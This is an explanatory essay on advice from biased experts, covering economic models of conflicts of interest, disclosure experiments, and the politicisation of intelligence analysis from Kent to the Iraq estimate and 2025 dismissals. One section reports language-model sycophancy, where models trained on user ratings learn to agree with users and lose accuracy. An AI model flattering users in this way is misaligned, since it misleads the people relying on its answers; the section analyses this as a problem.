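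Delegating the decision to the adviser removes both motives for gathering evidence, because the adviser no longer has anyone to persuade or any suspicion to dispel. In the example, the adviser's gain from evidence falls from 1.25 to 0.5.

### What decides between too much and too little

When an expert's aims differ from the decision-maker's, the cost of research matters as much as the size of the bias. The table compares expensive and cheap interviews in the customer interview example, with a bias of 0.1 and open learning. It shows the shareholders' losses, including the cost of any interviews they pay for. The last row assumes that the shareholders can threaten to stop listening.

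| Who does what | Interviews at 0.015 each | Shareholders' loss | Interviews at 0.001 each | Shareholders' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders research and decide | 1 | 0.0706 | 11 | 0.0238 |
| Manager researches and decides | 1 | 0.0656 | 11 | 0.0228 |
| Manager researches, shareholders decide | 3 | 0.0333 | 8 | 0.0300 |

When interviews are expensive, the manager does more of them than the shareholders would, and advice is the best arrangement by a wide margin. When they are cheap, the manager does fewer than the shareholders would, and advice is the worst arrangement. With eleven interviews, neighbouring estimates would be only 1/13 apart, far too close for the manager to report them honestly. The shareholders can usefully demand at most eight, and the manager then reports only whether zero, one to three, or at least four customers said yes. The manager has then learned more than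 it can share, which Pei's proof allows when learning is open.

Argenziano and colleagues find the same pattern more generally. The largest bias at which they can guarantee that advice is best falls towards zero as the cost of a trial does. In their calculations for low costs, advice is best if the bias is small, delegation if it is moderate, and the decision-maker's own research if it is large.

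Paying the expert can solve this problem. *Buying Opinions* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) shows that a decision-maker who can do so can get the expert to acquire any information she wants and report it honestly, even though no contract can specify how the expert learns or what it finds. If the expert is also risk-neutral, the decision-maker can reach the ideal outcome when she doesn't ask it to learn too much, when its cost of learning is low enough, or when she can impose large enough penalties. But many advisers work where such contracts are impossible. Che and Kartik mention lobbyists, politicians, scientists trying to sway public opinion, and government agencies, which can make only limited use of incentive pay.

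## Does it help to hide the decision-maker's aims or the expert's conflict of interest?

In most of the models so far, the expert knows exactly what the decision-maker wants and uses this to decide how far to exaggerate. The decision-maker knows exactly how biased the expert is and uses this to decide how much to discount the advice. Hiding either the decision-maker's aims or the expert's bias can improve the advice, but it makes some people worse off.

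### Rewarding agreement

A supervisor asks a worker to forecast demand. She wants to reward careful work, but she will not learn the true figure for years, so she judges the forecast against her own view. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows that this kind of subjective evaluation gives workers a reason to conform to the supervisor's opinion. The firm creates this problem by trying to encourage effort.

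A simple example shows how much advice can be lost this way. The state follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The supervisor's view and the worker's research finding each equal the state plus an error with variance 1. The worker's pay falls with the squared gap between his report and the supervisor's view. If the supervisor acted on her view alone, her expected loss would be 0.5.

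If the worker has no idea what the decision-maker thinks, his best guess at her view is also his best guess at the state, which is half his finding. He reports that guess, she works out his finding from it and combines the finding with her own view, and her expected loss falls from 0.5 to 0.333. If he knows her view exactly, he repeats it to her, and her loss stays at 0.5.

The supervisor does nearly as badly when the worker has only a vague idea of her view as when he knows it exactly. Suppose he gets a hint equal to her view plus an error with variance 1. His best report is then 0.6 times the hint plus 0.2 times his finding. She can't remove the hint from the report because she doesn't know the error, and her expected loss is 0.476. Even if the error has a variance of 9, her expected loss is 0.4.

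The hint also weakens the worker's reason to do any research. Without the hint, research cuts the expected gap between his report and her view from 2 to 1.5. With the first hint, it cuts the gap only from 0.67 to 0.60, so the same pay scheme rewards research less than a seventh as strongly.

Prendergast finds that firms may do best to give up incentive pay to keep workers honest. A worker on a fixed wage has no reason to flatter the supervisor, but also less reason to work hard. Prendergast adds that the pressure to conform causes inefficiency even when workers don't mind risk, and probably leads firms to centralise more decisions.

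A supervisor who can keep her view to herself avoids this choice, but the worker may then waste effort. Suppose the state is the sum of two unrelated parts, each with variance 1, and she knows one of them. If the worker has time to study only one part and doesn't know which one she knows, he will duplicate her work half the time, and her expected loss is 0.5 instead of 0. She can prevent this by telling him which part she knows, but not what she concluded about it.

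### Keeping the decision-maker's aims secret

Hiding a supervisor's aims has a different effect from hiding her opinion about the facts. In the running example, the manager wants an investment 0.1 above the state. Suppose the shareholders want an investment equal to either the state or the state plus 0.2, perhaps because of their tax position. They know which, but the manager thinks the two are equally likely.

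The manager will now report the state exactly, because it can't tell which way to shade the report. An exact report puts the investment either 0.1 below or 0.1 above the manager's ideal, for an expected loss of 0.01. Adding an amount d to the report would raise that loss to 0.01 + d². With exact reporting, the shareholders' loss falls from 0.0308 to zero.

This depends on the manager's uncertainty being balanced. With squared losses, the manager behaves as if its bias were the average of the possible gaps between its aim and the shareholders'. If the manager thinks the shareholders are three times as likely to want the decision to match the state as to want the alternative, the average gap is 0.05 and the shareholders' loss is 0.0159.

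Secrecy does not help shareholders on average if the manager knows which way their aims differ from the manager's but not by how much. If the gap is 0.05 or 0.15 with equal probability, the manager acts as though it were 0.1, and the shareholders lose 0.0308 whichever gap they have. If the manager knew the gap, the shareholders would lose 0.0159 when it was small and 0.0433 when it was large, or 0.0296 on average. So secrecy hurts the shareholders whose aims are closest to the manager's. Announcing that their gap is small would not help them, because shareholders with a large gap would announce the same thing.

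### Language models that agree with the user

AI developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that match what they already believe. The models can therefore learn to agree with whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the answers had become too flattering. One change in the update was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Like Prendergast's supervisor, a rater often can't check an answer, so she judges it by comparing it with her own view.

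Researchers can measure sycophancy by asking a model the same question with and without a user's opinion attached. Some change in the answer may be reasonable, since the user's opinion can be evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model answers correctly 80 per cent of the time without seeing the user's opinion. The user is right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the model's. When the two disagree, the model's answer is more likely to be right, so a model built for accuracy would not switch. If the model adopts the user's answer in half of the disagreements, its accuracy falls to 70 per cent. If it always does so, its accuracy falls to 60 per cent and the user learns nothing from it.

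In a case like this, the user loses little by withholding her opinion, because she can combine it with the model's answer herself if she has some idea how reliable each is. She loses more by withholding her reasons for it. A patient who doesn't mention her theory of what is wrong may also leave out the symptom that suggested it. She could describe the symptom and ask for a diagnosis before giving her theory. Even then, the wording of her question can reveal what she believes, and in the supervisor's case a vague hint was enough to spoil most of the advice.

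### An expert who may be biased in either direction

The expert's bias can also be hidden from the decision-maker. Laws and professional codes usually require experts to disclose conflicts of interest so that people can allow for them. In theory, disclosure can backfire even when everyone is perfectly rational.

Suppose the shareholders know that their manager's ideal investment is 0.1 away from the state, but not in which direction. Half of all managers want to invest too much and half too little. The manager can then name its ideal investment, and the shareholders will follow it. If the manager says 0.5, the state is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, so the shareholders' best estimate is 0.5. They know the proposal is off by exactly 0.1, but they can't correct it.

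Near the ends of the scale, the shareholders could tell from a proposal which way the manager was biased. Only a manager who wanted to invest too much would propose more than 0.9, and would do so when the state was above 0.8. Those states average 0.9, so the shareholders invest 0.9 and no more. For the same reason, they never invest less than 0.1.

The shareholders' expected loss is 0.0087, compared with 0.0308 if they knew the direction. The best form of delegation gives the same loss, but it requires the shareholders to bind themselves. The manager also gains, with its expected loss falling from 0.0408 to 0.0027. If a new rule forced the manager to disclose the direction, its advice would again be only "low" or "high".

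Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, find that in many situations the expert and the decision-maker are both better off if the expert doesn't have to disclose their bias. When the bias is hidden, the more biased type of expert can communicate more precisely, and the less biased type may also be able to if the types are biased in different directions.

Hiding the bias can help even if the odds aren't exactly even. If 60 per cent of managers want to invest too much, shareholders who see a proposal of 0.5 expect a state of 0.48. The manager then has some reason to exaggerate and can report only which interval the state falls in. In the middle of the scale, each interval has to be 0.08 longer than the one below it, compared with 0.4 when the bias is known. The shareholders' loss is about 0.0131, less than half of what it would be with disclosure.

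### When the bias can only go one way

Hiding a bias is less useful if everyone knows its direction. Suppose half of managers have no bias and the other half want to invest 0.1 too much. With disclosure, the shareholders lose nothing with an unbiased manager and 0.0308 with a biased one, an average of 0.0154. Without disclosure, they have to treat every report as possibly inflated. They lose about 0.0128 with an unbiased manager and 0.0195 with a biased one, an average of 0.0161.

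Here secrecy protects the biased manager but hurts the unbiased one, who can no longer convince anyone that their figures are sound. The shareholders end up slightly worse off.

Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, study financial analysts whose employers may have other business with the companies they rate. Some analysts want investors to value a company accurately and others don't, but investors can't tell which is which. Morgan and Stocken show that any such uncertainty prevents analysts from revealing everything they know. Categories like the "buy" and "sell" ratings used by brokerages then arise in equilibrium. Honest analysts can credibly convey bad news under some conditions, but never good news.

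The reason is clearest when the conflicted analysts have a very large bias. Suppose half of all analysts are honest, and the other half want investors to value the company at least 0.6 too high on the scale from 0 to 1. In the most informative equilibrium, a conflicted analyst always says "buy". An honest one reports the exact value if it is below 0.586 and says "buy" if it is higher.

Investors who hear "buy" estimate the value at 0.586, because the advice may come from a conflicted analyst, who would give it whatever the company was worth. They can believe any lower figure, since no conflicted analyst would give one. But an honest analyst who thinks a company is worth 0.95 can't convince investors of it, because every conflicted analyst would copy any message that raised their estimate above 0.586.

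Some evidence on real stock ratings fits this pattern. Wang finds that the recommendations of analysts at banks with ties to the company being rated differ from those of other analysts only in the "Strong Buy" category. "Buy" recommendations outnumbered "sell" recommendations by about 6 to 1 in the early 1990s and 50 to 1 by the end of the decade, according to figures quoted in Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in 2001, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated it "Buy" or "Strong Buy".

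The table compares the shareholders' expected losses for different mixes of managers. The last row uses the same numbers as the stock analysts.

| Possible managers | Loss if the bias is hidden | Loss if it is disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of 0.1 upwards or downwards, equally likely | 0.0087 | 0.0308 |
| Bias of 0.1, upwards 60 per cent of the time | 0.0131 | 0.0308 |
| No bias or 0.1 upwards, equally likely | 0.0161 | 0.0154 |
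| No bias or at least 0.6 upwards, equally likely | 0.0572 | 0.0417 |

Hiding the expert's bias mainly helps when the bias could favor either direction. A client usually knows which way a commission biases an adviser, and in that case secrecy protects the adviser more than the client.

### When an expert can hide evidence but not fake it

Disclosure can also change how people interpret silence. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) considers an expert who may have no evidence. If the decision-maker knows that the expert favours high actions, she takes silence as a sign that he is hiding unfavourable evidence and chooses a lower action, as in Che and Kartik's model. If he really had no evidence, the lower action is a mistake, and she would have done better not to know about his bias.

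For example, suppose the expert has no evidence half the time and otherwise knows the state, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the decision-maker knows that the expert's bias is 0.1 upwards, she responds to silence by choosing 0.48. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 upwards or downwards, she chooses 0.50. Her expected loss is 0.0432 in the first case and 0.0430 in the second, so disclosing the bias hardly harms her.

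When the expert's bias is 0.3, disclosing its direction helps the decision-maker. An expert who favours high actions then hides everything below the decision-maker's response to silence. A decision-maker who knows the direction responds to silence with 0.41 and loses 0.0572, compared with 0.50 and 0.0625 if she doesn't know it. The paper also finds that mandatory disclosure hurts the decision-maker when the expert's bias is small.

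### Coin jars and house prices

These models assume that people discount biased advice correctly. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this assumption in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They suspected that clients would discount too little. They also suspected that advisers might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest, both to offset the expected discount and because they would feel less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

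Cain's dissertation describes the experiment in detail. The researchers assigned 147 students to be advisers or clients. Advisers could examine a jar of coins closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Clients saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, received an adviser's written suggestion and then guessed the value. The researchers paid clients for accuracy, and paid advisers either for their client's accuracy or for how far the client's guess exceeded the true value. Some clients whose advisers earned more from high guesses read a note in large, bold type telling them so. The jars held $18.16 on average.

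| | No conflict | Conflict, hidden | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Client's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4, but clients moved only about $2.50 further from the advice than before. The clients' pay fell by about a fifth, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

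Cain acknowledges a flaw in the coin study. People tend to undervalue jars of coins, so inflated advice sometimes brought clients' estimates closer to the true value. This is why clients whose advisers had a hidden conflict of interest did about as well as clients whose advisers had none.

A second experiment, with 261 participants, avoided the problem by using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each client kept the same adviser for four rounds. Advisers with a hidden conflict of interest suggested prices $31,351 above their own private estimates, while those who had to disclose it in a handwritten note suggested prices $51,562 above theirs. Clients discounted the advice by $25,609 with disclosure and $11,216 without it, but the larger discount did not offset the higher suggestions. Clients earned 87 cents a round with disclosure and $1.37 without it.

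Clients probably discounted too little because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure 50 per cent too high or too low. The researchers warned some of them that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up, or down. The suggested figures strongly affected the answers, but the warnings had no significant effect.

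### Does the result hold up?

In further studies reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) find that clients discount biased advice better if they see it next to unbiased advice, with the contrast pointed out. A 2019 direct replication of the house-price experiment again found that advisers exaggerated more after disclosure, but found little or no support for separate effects on clients' estimates, accuracy or discounting. When the researcher combined the replication with the original study, clients still earned less with disclosure. I think the effect on advisers is better established than the effect on clients.

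Other researchers have found that disclosure works in more realistic conditions. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three of these studies. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when clients got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when clients could punish bad advice, and Sah when advisers worked under a strong norm of putting clients first.

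Cain and Banker answer that these experiments made lying too obvious. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew the true value within a narrow range, and many gave figures outside it, so clients could see from the feedback that these advisers had lied. In Church and Kuang's experiment, an adviser who gave bad advice was certain to pay a penalty if the client chose to impose one. By contrast, a doctor who prescribes a sponsor's drug can usually believe, or at least claim, that it is the best choice, and nobody can prove otherwise. The objection is fair, although Cain is defending his own earlier work.

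Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran an experiment that avoids the problem. Their experts judged the value of coins from photographs, so nobody could prove that a wrong estimate was a lie. The experts still had a reputation to protect, because clients rated them from one to five stars, saw the average ratings and chose between two experts. An expert earned 75 cents each time a client chose them and another 50 cents if the client then picked a particular jar.

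Without disclosure, the experts' estimates showed no systematic bias, so the ratings were enough to keep them honest. With disclosure, the experts overstated the value of the jar they were paid to favor, and clients didn't fully allow for it. Only 72 people took part, 36 in each version, so the result needs to be replicated. The result suggests that a warning can weaken an adviser's sense that clients expect honesty.

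Disclosure can also put pressure on clients. Cain and Banker describe experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain in which people felt obliged to follow advice they distrusted, because refusing would look like an accusation. In one experiment, participants chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other, and most conflicted advisers recommended the worse one. The share of participants who followed the advice was 52 per cent when the adviser said nothing about the conflict and 81 per cent when the adviser disclosed it. In a related test, 84 per cent followed the advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, but only 52 per cent did when a third party disclosed it.

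### Disclosure outside the laboratory

Rose, Sah and colleagues, in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, sent letters to a random selection of 1,903 hospital patients whose doctors had each received more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. Patients who got letters knew more about their doctors' financial ties, but their trust in their doctor or hospital did not change significantly, and they were just as likely to keep their appointments.

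Studies that Deck and Tracy summarise found mixed effects from laws that require companies to publish their payments to doctors. After Massachusetts passed one, doctors there prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. The federal law of 2012 barely changed the average payment, but companies paid more money to fewer doctors. In states with disclosure laws, payments fell for doctors who had been getting less than $100 and rose for those who had been getting more.

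Disclosure seems most useful when an adviser can get rid of the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments with real money in which disclosure helped if advisers could avoid conflicts. An adviser who would have to announce a payment may prefer to turn it down. In the running example, a manager who gives up its bias reduces the shareholders' loss from 0.0308 to zero, which no amount of secrecy about the bias could achieve.

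## Should intelligence analysts be shielded from what policymakers want?

Intelligence analysts work for people who often state their beliefs in public. In Prendergast's model, a worker who knows his supervisor's opinion repeats it back to her, and governments have worried for decades that their analysts do the same. One remedy is to keep analysts away from policymakers. A rough survey limits what a manager knows about the state, whereas this remedy is meant to hide only what the decision-maker hopes to hear. The intelligence service still wants its analysts to know as much as possible about the state, which here means conditions in foreign countries.

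### Kent's bargain

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who had run a research division in America's wartime intelligence service, set out the classic position on separating analysts from policymakers in *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949). He had seen analysts work without that separation after the war, when the State Department took over his research unit and scattered its staff among the bureaus that made policy, where they worked directly for the assistant secretaries. Kent resigned in 1946.

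Davis, who served under Kent at the CIA, describes Kent's argument in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*. Kent thought analysts had enough trouble reaching sound judgements without worrying about which conclusions their bosses wanted. He thought good management could reduce other drawbacks of working for policy officials, such as trivial questions and lower research standards, but he saw no such cure for analysts skewing their findings to fit their bosses' wishes and fears. He therefore proposed that analysts have their own organisation, and that they and policy officials work hard to get to know each other.

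In 1949 Kent, who is often cited as the advocate of distance, thought it more dangerous for analysts to be too far from policymakers than too close. He thought analysts needed guidance, by which he meant knowledge of what policymakers were trying to do, but he wanted to keep their work free of the "slant" or "line" that a policy office would like them to take. He grew more wary in the 1960s, when he ran the CIA office that wrote national estimates, and warned a colleague that analysts who went downtown to deal with policymakers would "begin to serve power rather than truth".

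A small example shows why Kent wanted analysts to have guidance but not to slant their findings. Suppose a minister's decision depends on one of four unrelated questions, whose answers each have a variance of 1, and an analyst has time to answer only one. An analyst who isn't told which question matters picks the right one a quarter of the time, so the minister's expected loss is 0.75. An analyst who knows the question and the answer the minister hopes for may shift the finding half a unit toward that answer, and a minister who takes the finding at face value then loses 0.25. If the analyst knows the question but not the hoped-for answer, the minister loses nothing. With these numbers, the minister does better with a slanted answer to the right question than with an honest answer to a random one.

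### The case for closeness

Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly headed the Latin American branch of the CIA's analytical office, attacked Kent's book in a 1949 review. He thought analysts should help leaders influence events, not just predict them. He considered a forecast that Charles de Gaulle would come to power in six months less useful than an explanation of which outside actions would make that more or less likely. He argued that analysts couldn't provide such explanations if they had to treat American policy as outside their job.

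Over the next three decades the distance between analysts and policymakers grew anyway. President Eisenhower held regular meetings on national security, with intelligence estimates in the briefing books, while President Kennedy made decisions more informally and often before the analysts could contribute. In the early 1960s the CIA moved from central Washington to suburban Virginia. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger thought poorly of the CIA's analysis and increasingly bypassed the agency. According to Davis, analysts came to see the lack of guidance as no great obstacle, because they expected the quality of their work to get attention.

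Robert Gates, who had worked on the White House's National Security Council staff in the 1970s, took charge of the CIA's analysis in 1982. He complained that its analysts knew how every government in the world worked except their own. He argued that they couldn't provide relevant or timely intelligence unless they were "down in the trenches with the policymakers", and he wanted every assessment to spell out what its findings meant for American policy. Experienced analysts on a course that Davis taught regularly cited Kent to resist Gates's approach.

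When President George H. W. Bush nominated Gates to run the CIA in 1991, critics accused him of slanting intelligence. One charge concerned the 1981 attempt to kill Pope John Paul II, which policymakers were eager to link to the Soviet Union. In The National Interest's *Harold P. Ford and the Integrity of Intelligence*, Paul Pillar, a former senior CIA officer, says Gates ordered a paper that gathered as much evidence as possible of Soviet involvement, but never one making the opposite case. Gates denied having pressured the analysts, and the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that he rebutted 20 specific allegations. The Senate confirmed him. In *Guarding Against Politicization*, Gates (1992) told CIA staff that he was troubled by even the perception that something had tainted their search for truth.

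Some people still argue that analysts should work closely with policymakers. A paper from fp21 (2023), a group that works on reforming foreign policy, discusses placing analysts inside policy offices.

### Direct and indirect politicisation

Pillar's *The Perils of Politicization* defines politicisation as compromising the objectivity of intelligence, or of how people use it, to serve policy or political aims. In the direct form, someone in authority presses analysts to change a judgement. For example, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, CIA analysts drafted a pessimistic estimate of the war in Vietnam. John McCone, the CIA's director, sent it back and told them to heed the more optimistic views of military and civilian policy officials. The analysts revised it, but events bore out their first draft, and McCone apologised to them.

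Pillar thinks direct pressure is uncommon and often fails, because analysts recognise it as improper and resist. Indirect pressure requires no order, because analysts adjust their work to what they know policymakers will welcome. Pillar says they learn this mostly from policymakers' public statements of their aims and arguments, as any observant citizen could.

Indirect politicisation doesn't require much cowardice, because the evidence on most intelligence questions is weak enough for a slight preference to change an analyst's conclusion. In August 1964, analysts at the US National Security Agency had to decide from unclear intercepted messages whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers a second time. An agency historian called the question an "analytic coin toss". President Johnson's administration wanted to announce an attack, and the analysts concluded that there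 had been one. Later research suggests they were wrong.

Managers can have the same effect by asking tougher questions about drafts that policymakers won't like. Suppose that twelve teams separately study whether a country has a certain weapon, and that each team has a 70 per cent chance of being right. Six teams say yes and six say no, so a policymaker who started at even odds should stay there. But if she wants to hear yes, and the managers release all six papers for and only three of the six against, she would put the chance that the weapon exists at 93 per cent if she took the papers at face value. She could correct the error only if she knew about the papers she hadn't seen. Checking the wording of each paper she read would reveal nothing wrong, because each one would be honest.

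### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint product, on Iraq's weapons. They judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, had biological weapons, probably held up to 500 tons of chemical weapons, and was developing drones probably meant to deliver biological agents. American and British forces invaded in March 2003. Investigators then searched the country, and the WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005) concludes that these assessments "were all wrong". President George W. Bush had appointed the commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, to find out why.

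The nuclear judgement relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies, led by the CIA, thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the Energy Department and analysts at the State Department thought they were more likely for conventional rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, and investigators later concluded that they were for rockets.

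The judgement about biological weapons depended almost entirely on an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball. He was the source of more than 100 reports about mobile weapons laboratories, and he had made up the information in them. The foreign intelligence service handling him wouldn't let American officers interview him before the war.

According to the commission, the analysts' starting assumption, that Iraq probably still had hidden weapons, was reasonable given its history. But the assumption hardened until they were in effect asking for proof that Iraq did not have weapons. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, they treated the claim as a cover story. The public also saw a firmer version of the estimate than officials did. *Analysts and Policymakers* (Wald, 2006), written by a member of the commission, reports that the public version left out 15 of the 40 caveats in the classified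 text.

### What the reviews found about pressure

The Senate Intelligence Committee reported first, in July 2004, and found no evidence that officials had tried to coerce or pressure analysts into changing their judgements on Iraq's weapons. The committee's Democrats had approved the report but disputed this finding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*. They argued that senior officials had created an "environment of intense pressure" by stating their conclusions forcefully in public. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Panel Blasts Pre-War Intelligence* notes, for instance, that before the agencies finished the estimate, Vice President Dick Cheney had said that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons.

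The British review, led by the former civil service head Lord Butler, also reported in July 2004. Butler found no deliberate distortion, but he found that the government's wish for a public dossier to support its policy had strained the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's top assessments, as it tried to stay neutral. He recommended that the committee's chairman be someone clearly beyond influence, and so probably in his last post.

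The Silberman-Robb commission found in 2005 that analysts "universally asserted" that political pressure had never made them alter a judgement. It blamed thin evidence and poor analytical work instead. But its conclusion on politicisation also said that the pervasive belief that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction affected the analysis (OnTheIssues, 2005). The commission also described an environment that "did not encourage skepticism" and daily reports to the president that seemed to be "selling" intelligence to keep his interest (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

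Critics thought these reviews had looked for the wrong thing. An article in Slate complains that the commission counted only blunt corruption as politics. It adds that the commissioners had a reason to avoid a harsher finding, because they needed the president who had appointed them to adopt their reforms. Joshua Rovner, a political scientist, argues in *Fixing the Facts* (2011) that leaders politicise intelligence when they have publicly committed themselves to a policy that faces strong opposition at home, since the agencies' support helps them win the argument. He thinks this happened in Washington and London in 2002.

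The timing gives the critics some support. The Carnegie Endowment points out that in early 2002 the agencies' consensus was that war and inspections had destroyed most of Iraq's weapons, and there was no direct evidence that any chemical or biological ones remained. By October the agencies were much more certain that Iraq had weapons. But Curveball had appeared by 2000, before Bush took office, and the commission notes that other countries' major intelligence services also believed Iraq had weapons.

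The agencies' work on Iraq and al-Qaeda complicates both accounts. Analysts told the Senate committee that they had felt the most pressure on this question, especially from the Defense Department, and that officials had repeatedly had them search old reports again for missed connections. Yet they kept their view that occasional contacts did not amount to a formal relationship, which the committee thought reasonable. Their assessment of Iraq's weapons was wrong, though they reported less pressure on that question.

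This fits two explanations. Pillar claims that analysts can resist direct pressure better than they can resist a shared expectation, and adds that the fight over al-Qaeda used up some of their willingness to raise doubts about the weapons. The simpler explanation is that analysts sincerely believed Iraq had the weapons but did not believe it was allied with al-Qaeda.

Asking analysts whether they gave in is a fair test of direct pressure but a poor test of indirect pressure, which they may not have noticed. Pillar admits that investigators can rarely prove indirect politicisation, because nobody can show what the same service would have written under a different government. The best evidence on Iraq comes from Energy Department officials who had rejected the centrifuge theory. According to Wald, they told the commission that they still "went along" with the judgement on the nuclear programme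 because their department "didn't want to come out before the war" and contradict it. The pre-war climate probably didn't create the false belief that Iraq had weapons, but it seems to have removed some of the doubts that should have accompanied that belief.

### Safeguards on the written product

Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the agencies. Zulauf (2021) explains the three relevant sections in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*. Section 1017 requires the director to make sure that agencies carry out alternative analysis, which examines explanations other than the favoured one. Section 1019 requires finished intelligence to be objective, timely, based on all available sources and independent of political considerations. Section 1020 requires the director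 to appoint someone who can hear analysts' complaints about politicisation and open inquiries.

Intelligence Community Directive 203 turns these principles into rules. Analysts must be aware of their own assumptions, consider alternatives and state how likely and how certain their judgements are. They must not shape an assessment to support a particular policy or audience. The director's office also changed how the agencies write national estimates. Wald reports that each agency must now tell the others how confident it is in the sources it contributes.

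| Safeguard | What it changes | Does it hide policymakers' wishes? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate organisation (Kent) | Whom analysts work for | Partly |
| Alternative analysis | Which explanations they examine | No |
| Section 1019 and Directive 203 | How they reason and write | No |
| Ombudsman | Who hears their complaints | No |
| Stated confidence in sources | What agencies tell each other | No |

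The safeguards added after Iraq all protect what analysts write, but none limits what they know about policymakers. Directive 203 encourages analysts to learn more, since it requires them to show why their work matters to the people who receive it. Wald suggests going further by having agencies demand more certainty for some findings than for others, depending on how the findings will be used. An analyst would then have to know whether a judgement might help start a war.

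Barry Zulauf was ombudsman from 2018 to 2021, and one of his cases shows how much the post depends on individuals. In late 2020, analysts complained that officials were distorting assessments of Russian and Chinese interference in American elections. Everyone who spoke to Zulauf had first asked their managers for help, and almost no one had got any. He concluded that officials had broken the rules, and that the pattern led to the top of the director's office, where he worked.

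Zulauf had a signed resignation letter in his pocket when he and his deputy told the director, John Ratcliffe, that Ratcliffe was among those who had violated the law and the directive. Ratcliffe let the report go to the Senate unchanged. A director less willing to accept criticism could have made the inquiry far harder, and the law lets the director choose the ombudsman.

### The dismissals of 2025

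In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, claiming that Venezuela's government directed the gang. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the national estimates, concluded in April that Nicolás Maduro's government was probably not directing the gang's operations in the United States. FBI analysts partly disagreed, believing some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate. In May the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the council's acting chairman, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was working to end the politicisation of intelligence.

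According to emails reported by the *New York Times*, Gabbard's acting chief of staff had asked the council to rework an earlier version of its assessment so that opponents couldn't use it against her or the president. The April version still contradicted the president's claim. Direct pressure did not change the main judgement, as with al-Qaeda in 2002.

The second case followed American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. A preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which leaked within days, estimated that they had delayed Iran's programme by only a few months. Officials dismissed it as a low-confidence finding, and CIA director John Ratcliffe said newer intelligence showed that rebuilding would take years. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the DIA's head, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse,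 officially because of a loss of confidence in him. Hegseth removed two senior naval officers at the same time, and no official publicly linked Kruse's removal to the assessment.

The motives remain in dispute, but a leader can punish honest analysts for unwelcome findings even while sincerely trying to remove biased ones. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure of a claim and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that her analysts are hostile, in which case they would contradict her whatever the evidence. Honest analysts would be right 80 per cent of the time. If the analysts contradict her, the chance that they are hostile rises, by Bayes' rule, to 49 per cent. If she had thought the claim equally likely to be true or false, it would rise only to 33 per cent. A leader who is surer of a claim is therefore more likely to suspect honest analysts of disloyalty when they contradict it.

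### Can a service hide what everyone knows?

An analyst cut off from the White House in 2002 could still have read in the newspapers what the president and vice president believed about Iraq. In the example of the supervisor and the worker, even a vague hint of her view spoiled most of his advice, and a public campaign for war is a much clearer signal. Isolating analysts can hide policymakers' wishes only on subjects policymakers have said little about, where analysts feel the least need to please them.

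An intelligence service can hide more from analysts about who made a request and what answer they wanted. Analysts could tell from repeated questions about links between Iraq and al-Qaeda which answer officials hoped for. The questions also biased the overall picture, because the agencies responded with a stream of material on that one subject. Pillar notes that a policymaker may take such a stream as a sign that "there really must be something there", forgetting that her own interest prompted it. An office between analysts and policymakers could remove the requester's name and reword each request as a neutral question. It could also ask for the strongest case on each side, which Gates's critics say he failed to do over the attempt on the Pope's life. Analysts would still learn which subjects mattered, so their work would lose little relevance.

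Leaders could also keep their conclusions to themselves until the estimate arrives. They would then give analysts no hint of what they want, but Pillar observes that policymakers usually reach their conclusions early and then spend most of their effort on winning support.

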